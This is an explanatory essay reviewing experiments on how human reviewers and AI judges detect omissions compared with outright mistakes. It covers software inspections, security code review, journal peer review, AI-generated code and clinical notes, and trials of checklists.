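Between 1982 and 1984, Victor Basili and Richard Selby of the University of Maryland had 74 people, 42 students and 32 professionals, search small programs for faults. The professionals worked mostly on ground software for satellites. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) describes the experiment in full, and a journal article with the same title followed in 1987. Each of the four programs had a specification of about a page. One arranged text into lines, one plotted points on a grid, one managed short lists, and the longest, at 365 lines, kept a database of publications.

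The programs contained 34 faults. The original programmers had made many of them, and the researchers added others to two of the programs. Using much the same definitions as in the first section, Basili and Selby classified 24 as faults of commission and 10 as faults of omission, though they acknowledge that another analyst might have classified some differently.

Each person tested three programs, using a different method on each:

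- Code readers worked out from the source code what each part of the program did, built this up into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. They never ran the program.
- Functional testers wrote tests from the specification and ran them without seeing the code.
- Structural testers wrote tests from the code until they had run every statement in it. Only then did they get the specification, to judge whether the results were right.

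| Method | Omissions found | Commission faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 56% | 54% |
| Functional testing | 61% | 54% |
| Structural testing | 39% | 44% |
| All three | 52% | 51% |

The surviving scan of the report appears to give 81% for functional testers' omissions, but the overall average of 52% is consistent only with 61%.

Code readers therefore found omissions about as often as they found wrong code. Readers varied a lot, so the true gap could be about ten points in either direction, but omissions are unlikely to be much harder to find under these conditions.

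The conditions were favourable for finding omissions, because a reader with a one-page specification can go through it line by line and look for each requirement in the code. For instance, the specification for the text program required any run of spaces to become a single space, but the program never removed the extra ones. The plotting program was supposed to print a number where several points fell in the same place, but it always printed an asterisk. People also spent an average of more than three hours on each program, far longer than a doctor spends on an AI-written note.

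One omission was that the database program never checked whether it had run out of room to store references. No line in its specification required this check, so only a programmer who knew that storage is limited would have expected it. The published results don't show whether readers found this fault less often than the others.

All ten omissions could also produce a visibly wrong result. The list program's routine for reversing a list copied the last item into the first position without saving what was there, so given 1, 2, 3, it returned 3, 2, 3. This is an omission because the code that should have kept the 1 is missing, but anyone who tries the routine sees the error, and a careful reader can see that the code discards a value. The invoice page that shows customers each other's bills is harder to catch, because it looks correct to every customer who asks for their own.

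Structural testing was the only method that did worse on omissions than on commission faults, and 44% of the people using it found no omissions in their program. Basili and Selby expected this. If every test comes from a statement already in the program, nothing prompts the tester to check for what a missing statement should have done. Someone who reviews an AI summary by checking each of its sentences against the source has much the same problem. Structural testers also found fewer commission faults than the others, so part of their difficulty wasn't specific to omissions, but they trailed by about twice as much on omissions.

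The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults in each program, but they had found 50%. Code readers judged their own success most accurately. Functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the number of faults they had found, although most of the professionals believed functional testing was the most effective method. These estimates suggest that reviewers are more confident than they should be when they decide to stop looking.

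### Reviewers who were not thinking about security

In ordinary code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change, often without a specification, before it becomes part of the product. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested what reviewers notice when they do this. Its 146 participants, most of them working developers, reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays. The researchers told them the study was about improving code review and did not mention security.

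The change contained one of two vulnerabilities. For 80 participants, the program placed a user's text directly into a database command, which allows SQL injection. For the other 66, the program accepted a number from the user without checking that it was within the allowed range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

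| | SQL injection | Missing limit on a number |
|---|---|---|
| Found it in the first review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning, having missed it before | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 of 80 (19%) | 45 of 66 (68%) |

The percentages here come from the published counts. The paper's text gives 18% instead of 21%, and 40% instead of 32% for the share who eventually found the missing limit.

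By the test in the first section, this looks like a direct comparison between a mistake and an omission. A reviewer would fix the database command by replacing the unsafe line, and would fix the other vulnerability by adding a check. On that reading, developers were about three times as likely to notice the mistake. (Braz and colleagues describe them as seven times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.)

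However, Braz and colleagues did not design their experiment to compare mistakes with omissions. They treat both vulnerabilities as the same failure to check what a user enters, and chose them because only one is famous. SQL injection appears in textbooks and a well-known web comic. Reviewers who found it mostly said that it was common and easy to notice, or that they had met it before. Fame could account for the whole difference in detection, so the experiment can't show how much harder it is to notice that something is missing.

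The reviewers who found the missing limit most often credited a habit, such as always considering what a function receives from users. Nothing in the code had prompted them to ask about this, whereas the people who found the SQL injection had recognised something in the code.

Reviewers who missed the limit blamed a lack of attention (ten mentions), a focus on other aspects of the code (nine) or a lack of knowledge or experience (six). Another eight mentions came from reviewers who had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. The researchers had also planted this bug in both versions of the change. Finding a visible error may have convinced these reviewers that they had found what was wrong. Across all participants, though, those who found the bug were no more or less likely to find the vulnerability than those who didn't, so this probably didn't happen often enough to affect the overall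 result.

Participants' lack of attention to vulnerabilities came partly from how they understood the task. One participant who found the vulnerability only on the second look said that the first time they had been "more inclined to look for code correctness". Developers who habitually considered vulnerabilities when writing code, and those who reviewed code more often, did better in the first review. Security courses made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for other factors.

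The warning helped much more with the SQL injection than with the missing limit. Nearly half of those who had missed the injection evidently knew enough to recognise it and needed only a reason to look. Most of those who had missed the limit still couldn't find it when they knew something was wrong. The experiment had no group that looked again without a warning, so a second reading may explain some of the improvement. The researchers also didn't report how many false alarms the warning caused.

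The warning Braz and colleagues gave was also stronger than most warnings people get at work, because it was true and concerned the code in front of the reviewers. In the flight experiments, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction and had no effect, perhaps because it was there whether or not anything was wrong. A standing reminder to think about security is more like that label than like this warning.

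Reviewers can also miss vulnerabilities when finding them is their only task. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to search a small web application for security flaws. None of them found every known vulnerability, and more experienced developers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some developers may have seemed more skilled partly because they were more willing to report possible flaws.

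### What passed review in Chromium OS

Experiments like these use only a few vulnerabilities. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, collected hundreds from code reviews in Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system. They found 516 reviews in which someone had spotted a security defect before the change was merged. They then traced defects discovered later back to the changes that introduced them, and found 374 reviews in which reviewers had missed one.

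Comparing types of defect is more informative than the overall catch rate of 516 out of 890, because Paul and colleagues gathered the caught and missed defects in different ways, and the overall rate depends on how hard they searched for each. They sorted the defects by the standard catalogue of weaknesses, which doesn't separate omissions from mistakes, so the second column of this table classifies them approximately, by whether the fix mainly adds code or changes it.

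| Type of defect | Missing or wrong? | Caught in review | Missed in review | Caught, as share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | Wrong | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | Mostly missing | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Incorrect calculation | Wrong | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Faulty access control | Often missing | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Faulty checks on input | Often missing | 9 | 72 | 11% |
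| Incorrect conversion between types of data | Wrong | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Use of a resource after releasing it | Wrong | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Omissions were not always harder to notice, since the table has omissions and mistakes at both ends. Reviewers caught nearly every case in which a program failed to release a resource, which is an omission, but missed nearly every case in which a program used a resource it had already released, which is a mistake.

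Paul and colleagues explain the pattern by how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can learn the names of dangerous functions, and a line that reserves memory gives them reason to look for the line that releases it. The reservation is a visible sign of the missing release, like the gap in the circle. To see that a program uses memory after releasing it, a reviewer may have to follow that memory through several files. An access check can also be anywhere in the code. On the invoice page, the reviewer had to open another function to find out whether the code checked the visitor's identity.

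The number of directories a change touched had the largest influence on whether reviewers caught a defect, which fits this explanation. The more directories there were, the less likely reviewers were to catch it. They were more likely to catch a defect when the review was longer, when the change was a bug fix, and when they had often reviewed with the same author before. Surprisingly, reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss a defect. They may get the more difficult changes, or have less time for each one.

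The contrast between types is probably exaggerated, because Paul and colleagues found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 security-related words. Their list includes "race", "leak" and "overflow", which reviewers use for the kinds of defect near the top of the table, but it omits "validate". If a reviewer caught a missing check and wrote "please validate this value first", the search would have missed the comment unless it also contained a listed word. Reviewers may therefore have caught more missing input checks than the table shows.

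The other half of the sample is also biased, because it contains only defects that someone later found and recorded as security problems. If failing to release memory only makes a program unreliable, the omission may never be recorded as a security problem, and reviewers will seem to have caught almost all omissions of this kind. Neither bias easily explains why reviewers did so badly at catching uses of released memory and errors in converting data, which take context to notice. The amount of context needed therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the fault is an omission.

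Reviewers may also rarely mention security. Braz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Chromium in which only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws.

### Errors planted in journal manuscripts

A manuscript under peer review is more like an AI draft than a program is, because reviewers can't check it by running it. The best-known test of what journal reviewers notice is Schroter and colleagues' 2008 paper, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three reports of medical trials, one after another, each with nine major and five minor planted errors.

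The reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or about 29%. Some then had training, in person or from a self-teaching package. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0, and the training made little difference.

Reviewers most often noticed that the method of assigning patients to treatments was biased. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper reported this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. The error is a mistake rather than an omission, since the manuscript describes the method and a reader who knows how randomisation works can see the flaw. Conclusions that go beyond the results and an abstract that disagrees with the main text are also mistakes. The planted errors included omissions too, such as a missing calculation of how many patients the trial needed.

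Sorting the fourteen errors into omissions and mistakes and comparing the averages would be unwise. Some errors don't fit either group well. For example, a reviewer could fix a weak justification for doing a study by adding reasons or by replacing the ones given. The errors also differ in importance. A biased method of assigning patients can invalidate a whole trial, whereas the results of a trial with no sample-size calculation may still be sound. If reviewers reported the bias more often, that might be because it is more serious.

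Peer reviewers also choose what to mention. Someone who has found a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the missing details, and someone who notices a missing calculation may decide that it isn't worth a comment. Both would count as failures to detect the omission. Reviewers in code review experiments are usually told to report every fault, so if they don't mention one, that is better evidence that they didn't notice it.

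The omissions in the *BMJ* papers are also unusually predictable. Medical journals have published lists of what a trial report should contain, and a sample-size calculation is a standard item. Experienced reviewers might notice its absence quickly, just as the developers who always thought about user input noticed the missing limit. The lists would not help reviewers notice an omission particular to one study, such as a group of patients whom the researchers had left out of the paper altogether. The reviewers had the manuscript but not the trial's records, so they could not have noticed that however carefully they read.

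In the test of AI reviewers on psychology papers described earlier, the seven planted errors that every system missed were all omissions. We can't tell from the *BMJ* experiment whether human reviewers are also especially likely to miss omissions, but they found an average of only about three out of nine major errors.

### When an AI system wrote the code

None of the programs or manuscripts in these experiments came from a language model. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, by Perry and colleagues (2023), was the first well-known experiment on people using AI to write secure code, and it used an OpenAI model now several generations old. The 47 participants did security-related programming tasks, such as encrypting text, some with the AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe that their code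 was secure. People who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into their requests wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

Accepting a suggestion is a kind of review, but the experiment measured the finished code. The results don't separate flaws that participants overlooked in the assistant's suggestions from flaws they would have introduced themselves, and they don't compare omissions with mistakes. They are also out of date, because the newest models produce working code far more often, as the tests of security checks showed, though they still leave many checks out.

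There seems to be no published experiment measuring how many omissions and mistakes developers miss when they review code from 2025 or 2026 models. Older experiments give some idea of what to expect, because several conditions that helped their reviewers are different when an AI system is the author.

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the mix of errors. On a first reading, Braz's developers caught a famous flaw 65% of the time and an obscure one, a missing limit, 21% of the time. The *BaxBench* results suggest that AI models mostly avoid the famous flaw but often leave out less familiar steps. Suppose half of the vulnerabilities in a program are of the famous kind and half are missing limits. Reviewers who perform like Braz's would catch about 43% of them on a first reading. If a better model stopped making the famous mistakes, the program would be safer, but the same reviewers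 would catch only 21% of the remaining vulnerabilities. A company that tracks its reviewers' detection rate could mistake this drop for carelessness.

Basili and Selby's readers found omissions as easily as mistakes when they had a page of requirements to check against and hours to do it. Someone who asks an AI system for a program has often written only a short request, which may never have mentioned the missing check, as with the invoice page. Writing a fuller specification first would give them more to check the program against, but even a written specification can leave out something a programmer ought to know, as the one for the database program did.

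An AI agent can also make large changes that affect several parts of a project at once. The Chromium OS reviewers were less likely to catch defects in changes spread over many directories, and the types of defect they missed were mostly those that required understanding code elsewhere. A missing access check in an agent's work would be hard to notice for both reasons. This is an inference from how people reviewed each other's code, and a developer might read an agent's change more suspiciously than a colleague's.

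Familiarity with the author may also work differently when the author is an AI model. Chromium OS reviewers caught more when they and the author had often reviewed each other's work, perhaps because they had learned how that person wrote code and what they tended to forget. A developer can get to know an AI model in a similar way, and might learn, for example, that it reliably checks whether a visitor has logged in but not whose data the visitor is asking for. That knowledge goes out of date when the company replaces the model, and if the newer model makes fewer errors, reviewers have fewer chances to learn what it leaves out.

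Researchers could test much of this with existing materials. Zhao and colleagues had agents rewrite 186 features, and the tests that come with those features show which versions work and which are insecure. Developers could review some of the working versions alongside the original request, with half the developers told that some of the code was insecure. To tell whether reviewers miss a flaw because it is an omission or because it is unfamiliar, the selection would need to include some well-known omissions and some little-known mistakes. Braz's two vulnerabilities lacked this combination.

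## Whether a second AI model notices what the first left out

AI systems write drafts faster than people can check them, so companies often have an LLM judge read each draft first. A doctor who relies on the judge, as the students in the flight experiments relied on their aid, may miss whatever it doesn't flag.

### Finding deleted lines

The simplest test gives a model a text and a copy with some lines missing, and asks which lines are gone. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models this way on poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, with about a tenth of the lines deleted. A short conventional program could find every missing line. Scores combined precision and recall, so a model could not do well by copying out the whole text. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. No model scored above 40.0%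 on the code changes.

When Fu and colleagues asked three models to find lines from Harry Potter inserted into poems, the models scored about 99.5%. The same three scored between 30% and 74% at finding lines deleted from poems. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder omissions are to notice than ordinary mistakes, because a line of Harry Potter looks out of place in a poem, whereas a wrong number, such as 6.4 instead of the 4.6 in the zelprimide report, looks normal.

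Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models decide which parts of a text to use. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. As it works out what to write next, it gives each earlier token a weight. In simplified form, the weight of token *i* is:

αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

Here the query, *q*, represents what to search for, and the key, *kᵢ*, represents what token *i* can be matched on. A query can match the keys of an added line's tokens, but a deleted line has no tokens in the copy and so no keys to match. Because the attention weights always add up to 1, the model's attention goes to other text instead. The line is still in the original, but nothing there distinguishes it from the lines that were kept.

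To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where the missing lines were and how many there were, which would help any reader. A judge couldn't use markers on a real draft, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

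The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The test is also much easier than reviewing a clinical note, because the copy is supposed to contain every line of the original.

### The same gap in clinical notes and answer keys

Fox and colleagues tested eight judges on the pairs of notes described earlier, in which only one note has a planted error. The judges all used the same GPT-family model, which could not reason at length before answering. They differed in three ways: whether the instructions mentioned only unsupported content or also missing content, whether the judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, and whether the researchers asked it once or combined its answers from eight attempts.

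Counting ties as half, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the planted error was a mistake, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. The judge with the lowest omission score had no instruction to look for omissions, so its result isn't surprising, but the four judges that had one reached only 54% to 63%.

When shown one note at a time, without the error-free version for comparison, the AI judge that scored best on paired notes flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Another judge flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission, but also 32.1% of complete ones.

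Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with answer keys that list words sharing a meaning. They took 240 correct keys from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, and either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones. They asked models to repair the keys. Two small models, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, removed 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

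The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5% of the missing words, but it added an average of 5.5 unneeded words to each key that was already complete, compared with about 1.1 for the smallest model. Some of these additions may have been correct, because WordNet lacks some synonyms.

To remove that doubt, Chen and colleagues also used keys with a mechanical rule, such as picking the words that contain a double letter from a list of 15. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, could see the whole list. It removed 94% of the wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones, so the gap looks much smaller. But it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong words and nine for missing ones, and the nine could be due to chance. The subtraction may be too severe, because any unneeded addition seems to count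 as a false alarm, while only restoring the exact missing word counts as a success. The same problem affects removals, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

Other research mostly agrees. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Dahlberg and colleagues in which a clinical judge responded to deletions about half as strongly as to altered text. They also cite a contrary result from Hussain and colleagues, in which a model did better on omissions than on hallucinations in chatbot responses about mental health. However, that study's score depends on how common each error is. A judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates for both would score higher on the more common one, so the result may not reflect a better ability to notice omissions.

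### Asking the judge differently

New instructions can make a judge more likely to flag any text, whether or not it contains a mistake. When Fox and colleagues told a judge of the *MEDEC* texts, which contain no omissions, to check for completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged 96.8% of the texts with a mistake, up from 87.8%, and 72.9% of the correct texts, up from 52.8%. It became no better at telling the two apart.

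One of two changes to the instructions helped the judge flag more omissions. Composo, the evaluation-software company where Fox and colleagues did the research, already used a judge instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line did not help, and the judge flagged 13.1% of the notes with an omission, down from 16.4%. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share to 25.6%. False alarms stayed at 12.1% throughout, above the 10% that the team considered the most acceptable in a working system.

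Asking the same judge eight times and combining its scores raised the best design's paired result on omissions from 0.585 to 0.634. Combining scores can cancel out random errors, but it can't help much if the judge misses the same fact every time.

The team also tried GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a model diagnose the errors and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. One rewritten prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new ones. Another scored 0.4 points higher on new consultations, a difference well within random variation.

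One of GEPA's prompts, which told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, turned out to be useful later. It first seemed to be another failure because the judge had no room to carry out these steps at the original settings.

### Listing the facts first

Instead of asking whether anything is missing, Fox and colleagues had AI models work through the source in four steps:

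1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. It never sees the note, so the note's omissions can't influence the list.
2. A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the others by importance.
3. A checker decides whether each fact is fully, partly or not at all present in the note. Another check reviews the facts it judged absent.
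4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The third step replaces the open question with a series of checks for whether each fact is present. The last step also matters, because averaging the checks would hide an omission. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission 92.9%, since one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On one set of notes, flagging those with a low average found 7.6% of the omissions, while flagging those missing any critical fact found 20.6%, both with a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

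The alternative is a single request that uses GEPA's prompt and lets the model reason at length before it answers. The model gives a score out of ten, and any score below ten counts as a flag.

| Method | Paired score, mistakes | Paired score, omissions | Flawed notes flagged (omissions) | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% | Not compared here |
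| Fact-by-fact checks | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| Single request with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

The single request finds more omissions for a tenth of the price, but it returns only a score. The fact-by-fact method shows which fact is missing, such as a clindamycin allergy, and quotes the transcript as evidence. The doctor can check that omission in seconds, but given only a score of nine, would have to reread the whole note to find what is missing.

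The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement in the paired test. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its result from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate answer for each fact produced 0.786. Having to answer every item makes it harder for a judge to skim the list.

The test may favour the fact-by-fact method, because Fox and colleagues also built the benchmark by listing facts from transcripts, using the same AI model. However, they report that a cruder recipe, with different prompts and a different model to list the facts, did about as well in the paired test, which shows that the advantage doesn't depend on one model or prompt. The cruder recipe was useless as a working checker, since it listed about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of complete notes.

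Their other evidence is weaker. Fox, the lead author and a physician, reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had reached which conclusion. Fox sided with the fact-by-fact method every time, but also designed it and works at Composo. Nobody outside the team has reviewed the judges' decisions, though others could, because the company has published the benchmark and prompts.

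### Errors that the fact list misses

The fact-by-fact method, unlike the single request, is poor at detecting false statements. If an AI scribe invents a symptom, every fact from the transcript may still be in the note, so the note passes every presence check. The method's paired score on mistakes was 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the best ordinary judge, and in a smaller test it flagged only three of 20 notes that contained a mistake. Anyone using it would need a second judge to look for unsupported content.

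Neither method can detect when a fact is missing from its proper place in a note but stated in full elsewhere. Of the benchmark's 57 such notes, the fact-by-fact method flagged none and the single request flagged four, about the same rate at which it flagged complete notes.

Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, because the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of the 61 cases they constructed. This check would need rules about which facts belong in which section, and would raise false alarms if doctors organise their notes differently.

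### Stronger models and more time to reason

Whether ordinary judges can usefully detect omissions depends partly on the model. Fox and colleagues ran two of their eight designs on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of them, which gave a score for accuracy and completeness, flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of complete notes. With the same instructions, the GPT-family model flagged 4.7% and 5.7%, respectively.

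When the team instead counted any score below ten as a flag, Gemini found 44.9% of the omissions with 9.6% false alarms. It used one ordinary request and found more omissions than either fact-listing method, but raised more false alarms. The team discounts this result because the cutoff works only if the judge gives complete notes a perfect score, and they have no evidence that it would do so on other notes. Their own single-request method relies on the same behaviour. The stronger model's result therefore weakens the case that judges need a fact list to be useful, though the model still found mistakes much more easily than omissions (0.96 against 0.68 in the paired test).

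Giving a model time to reason helps some judges more than others. With the GPT-family model, an ordinary judge's paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.670 when it could reason at length. The score barely changed for a judge using a prompt carefully written for omissions, with eight worked examples. An ordinary judge with both the fact list and time to reason reached 0.699, below the 0.786 from fact-by-fact checks. Reasoning also improved the detection of mistakes, so the gap between detecting omissions and detecting mistakes didn't close.

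Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps models write answer keys, a task related to reviewing them. When a simple rule determined which words in a list belonged, GPT-5.1's score for completeness and accuracy rose from 0.67 without reasoning to 0.98 with it. Writing software tests is harder because there is no list of possible tests to work through. On that task, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not improve GPT-5.1's.

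The difference fits the results from clinical notes, where the transcript contains the items a note might have left out. Without such a source, a model may miss items even when asked repeatedly. Chen and colleagues had models write an answer key ten times, and the combined answers still contained at most 55% of the correct items.

### What an unflagged note tells the reviewer

These detection rates come from notes with one planted error. They changed sharply when Fox and colleagues ran the methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes. The fact-by-fact method flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others. The single request flagged 85.1% of the notes with an omission and 44.2% of the others. Some of the false alarms may be omissions that the audit had missed or rejected, but a doctor would still have to check them all.

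After the team chose a new threshold, the single request found 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. The best ordinary judge, with its original threshold, found 29.9% with 9.8% false alarms. On real notes, the main advantage of listing facts was therefore fewer false alarms. For 34 of the 45 flawed notes it flagged, the fact-by-fact method identified the fact that the audit had found missing.

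Suppose a clinic uses the single request with its new threshold on 1,000 notes, of which 154 have an omission, the rate in the scribe census. The check flags about 50 of those 154 notes and 44 of the other 846. Of the roughly 906 unflagged notes, 104 (11.5%) still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of all notes, so a doctor who sees no flag has little more reason to trust the note.

The benefit depends on whether the doctor still looks for omissions the checker didn't flag. Biro's physicians corrected about 30% of omissions without a checker, though in a different task. If a doctor kept up that rate and the checker's misses were unrelated to the doctor's, together they would catch about 52% (1 − 0.70 × 0.68). A doctor who read only the flagged notes would catch at most 32%, barely more than Biro's physicians did alone.

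## Trials of checklists and structured reading

An AI checker finds more omissions when it looks for each item on a list than when it answers a general question. The structural argument suggests that a checklist should help people in the same way, because it replaces "is anything missing?" with a series of closed questions. One item for the zelprimide summary might be "Does the summary state which patients the trial excluded?" A doctor who would never have thought of the heart caveat could answer that by looking for a single sentence.

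In most trials, reviewers with a checklist found about as many faults as reviewers without one. Results were better in some trials where reviewers followed a set procedure or where a specialist worked through the list. None of the trials used AI drafts.

### Reading requirements with a procedure

A requirements document describes what a program must do before anyone writes it. An omission there can carry through to the finished program, so software companies have several people inspect the document for faults. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, compared three inspection methods. Their 48 participants, all computer science graduate students, worked in teams of three to inspect two documents, one for a water-level monitoring system and one for a car's cruise control.

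- Unguided readers looked for faults however they liked.
- Checklist readers all had the same list of questions about possible faults.
- Scenario readers each followed a different step-by-step procedure for finding one group of faults. One looked for inconsistent types of data, one for incorrect functions, and one for ambiguous or missing functions.

The scenario method raised the detection rate by roughly 35% relative to checklists and unguided reading, so a team that would otherwise have found 40 of 100 faults would find about 54. Scenario readers found more of the faults their procedure targeted and no fewer of the rest. Checklist readers did no better than unguided ones.

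Checklist questions can be almost as open as the question they replace. A reader might be asked whether the described functions are enough to meet the system's goals, and one who hasn't noticed a missing function will probably answer yes. The scenario for missing functions instead had readers identify the events the system responds to and work out whether any sequence of them would produce no defined output. A reader might find, for example, that the document doesn't say what happens when a driver brakes and presses "resume" at the same moment, an omission that nobody had put on a list.

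The experiment doesn't show how much the procedures helped with omissions, because the third scenario combined missing functions with ambiguous ones. Later experiments also gave conflicting results on whether scenarios help at all. Porter and Votta's follow-up, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the test with 18 professional developers and found the same pattern. Miller, Wood and Roper (1998) also found scenarios better than checklists. But Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), who used the original team's materials, found no advantage for scenarios.

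The evidence on checklists is a little more consistent. Lanubile and Visaggio found no significant difference between reading requirements with a checklist and reading them without guidance. For program code, a few experiments with students favoured checklists, and in one of them checklist users raised half as many false alarms, but another experiment found no difference.

Hatton (2008) tested code checklists in 308 inspections by working engineers over three years and found no evidence that the checklists significantly improved the results. The engineers found about 53% of the faults on average, close to the 51% in Basili and Selby's experiment. The number of faults they found per hour varied by a factor of ten. Differences that large between people would make a modest benefit from a checklist hard to detect, and a result for all faults together could hide a benefit confined to omissions.

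### A request to look, with and without a list

In the experiment on missing input checks described earlier, developers found more vulnerabilities after a warning, but no group reviewed the code again without a warning. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, addressed this by randomly assigning 150 developers to four groups, which all reviewed the same 160 lines of website registration code.

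The code had two security flaws. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated scrambling method that attackers can break quickly. One group received no instructions about security, and the other three learned that the researchers were interested in security problems. Of those three, one also had a checklist of 22 questions, and another had a checklist of only the seven questions relevant to this code.

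| What the reviewers received | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Request to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Request and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Request and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The percentages come from the published counts. The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.

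Braz and colleagues describe reviewers who received the request as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is again an odds ratio. Reviewers who received only the request were about three times as likely to notice MD5 as those who did not receive it. They were also about 15 times as likely to notice the logged password, although that ratio depends on the single person in the comparison group who found it.

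Adding a checklist made no significant difference. The two checklist groups combined found the logged password 46% of the time and MD5 63% of the time, compared with 46% and 61% for the request alone. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence intervals extend to about 20 percentage points in either direction, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

The checklist helped some reviewers. One noticed what the program wrote to its log only after a question on the list prompted a second look. But another read the question about cryptographic methods and still approved MD5, not knowing it was weak. Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 thought it was helpful, and ten said they could have found the flaws without it.

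This experiment provides less evidence about omissions than it seems to, because both flaws were mistakes in visible lines of code, one that logged a password and one that used MD5. Checklists should help most when nothing on the page prompts reviewers to look for a flaw. The experiment also had no group with a checklist but no request to consider security. In a workplace where nobody mentions security, a checklist might prompt reviewers to look for security flaws, as the request did here.

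### Reminding journal reviewers what to look for

Medical journals offer a better test for omissions because they have agreed lists of what an article should contain. CONSORT is the standard list for reports of randomised trials, and SPIRIT is the equivalent for trial protocols, the plans researchers write beforehand. The items include the main outcome, the planned number of patients, and how the researchers kept the next patient's treatment assignment hidden.

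Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials with seven journals. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed the reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each, and asked them to check for the items and request anything missing. The other manuscripts had the journal's usual review. Assessors who did not know each manuscript's group then read the published articles.

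| Type of article | Published articles | Items adequately reported, with reminder | Items adequately reported, without reminder | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial results | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Neither trial found a clear improvement. The published articles might have stayed the same because reviewers ignored the email, or because authors ignored the reviewers. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?* by reading the reviewers' reports on 533 of the manuscripts. The reminder did make reviewers raise more omissions and unclear passages. At least one reviewer asked for clarification of 21.1% of the ten items with the reminder, compared with 13.1% without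 it.

Ramirez and colleagues conclude that most of this eight-point gain was later lost, because journals rejected many of the manuscripts and authors adequately addressed only about 55% of the requests. They put the gain at 4.2 points for manuscripts that were eventually published and 2.6 points for requests that authors met.

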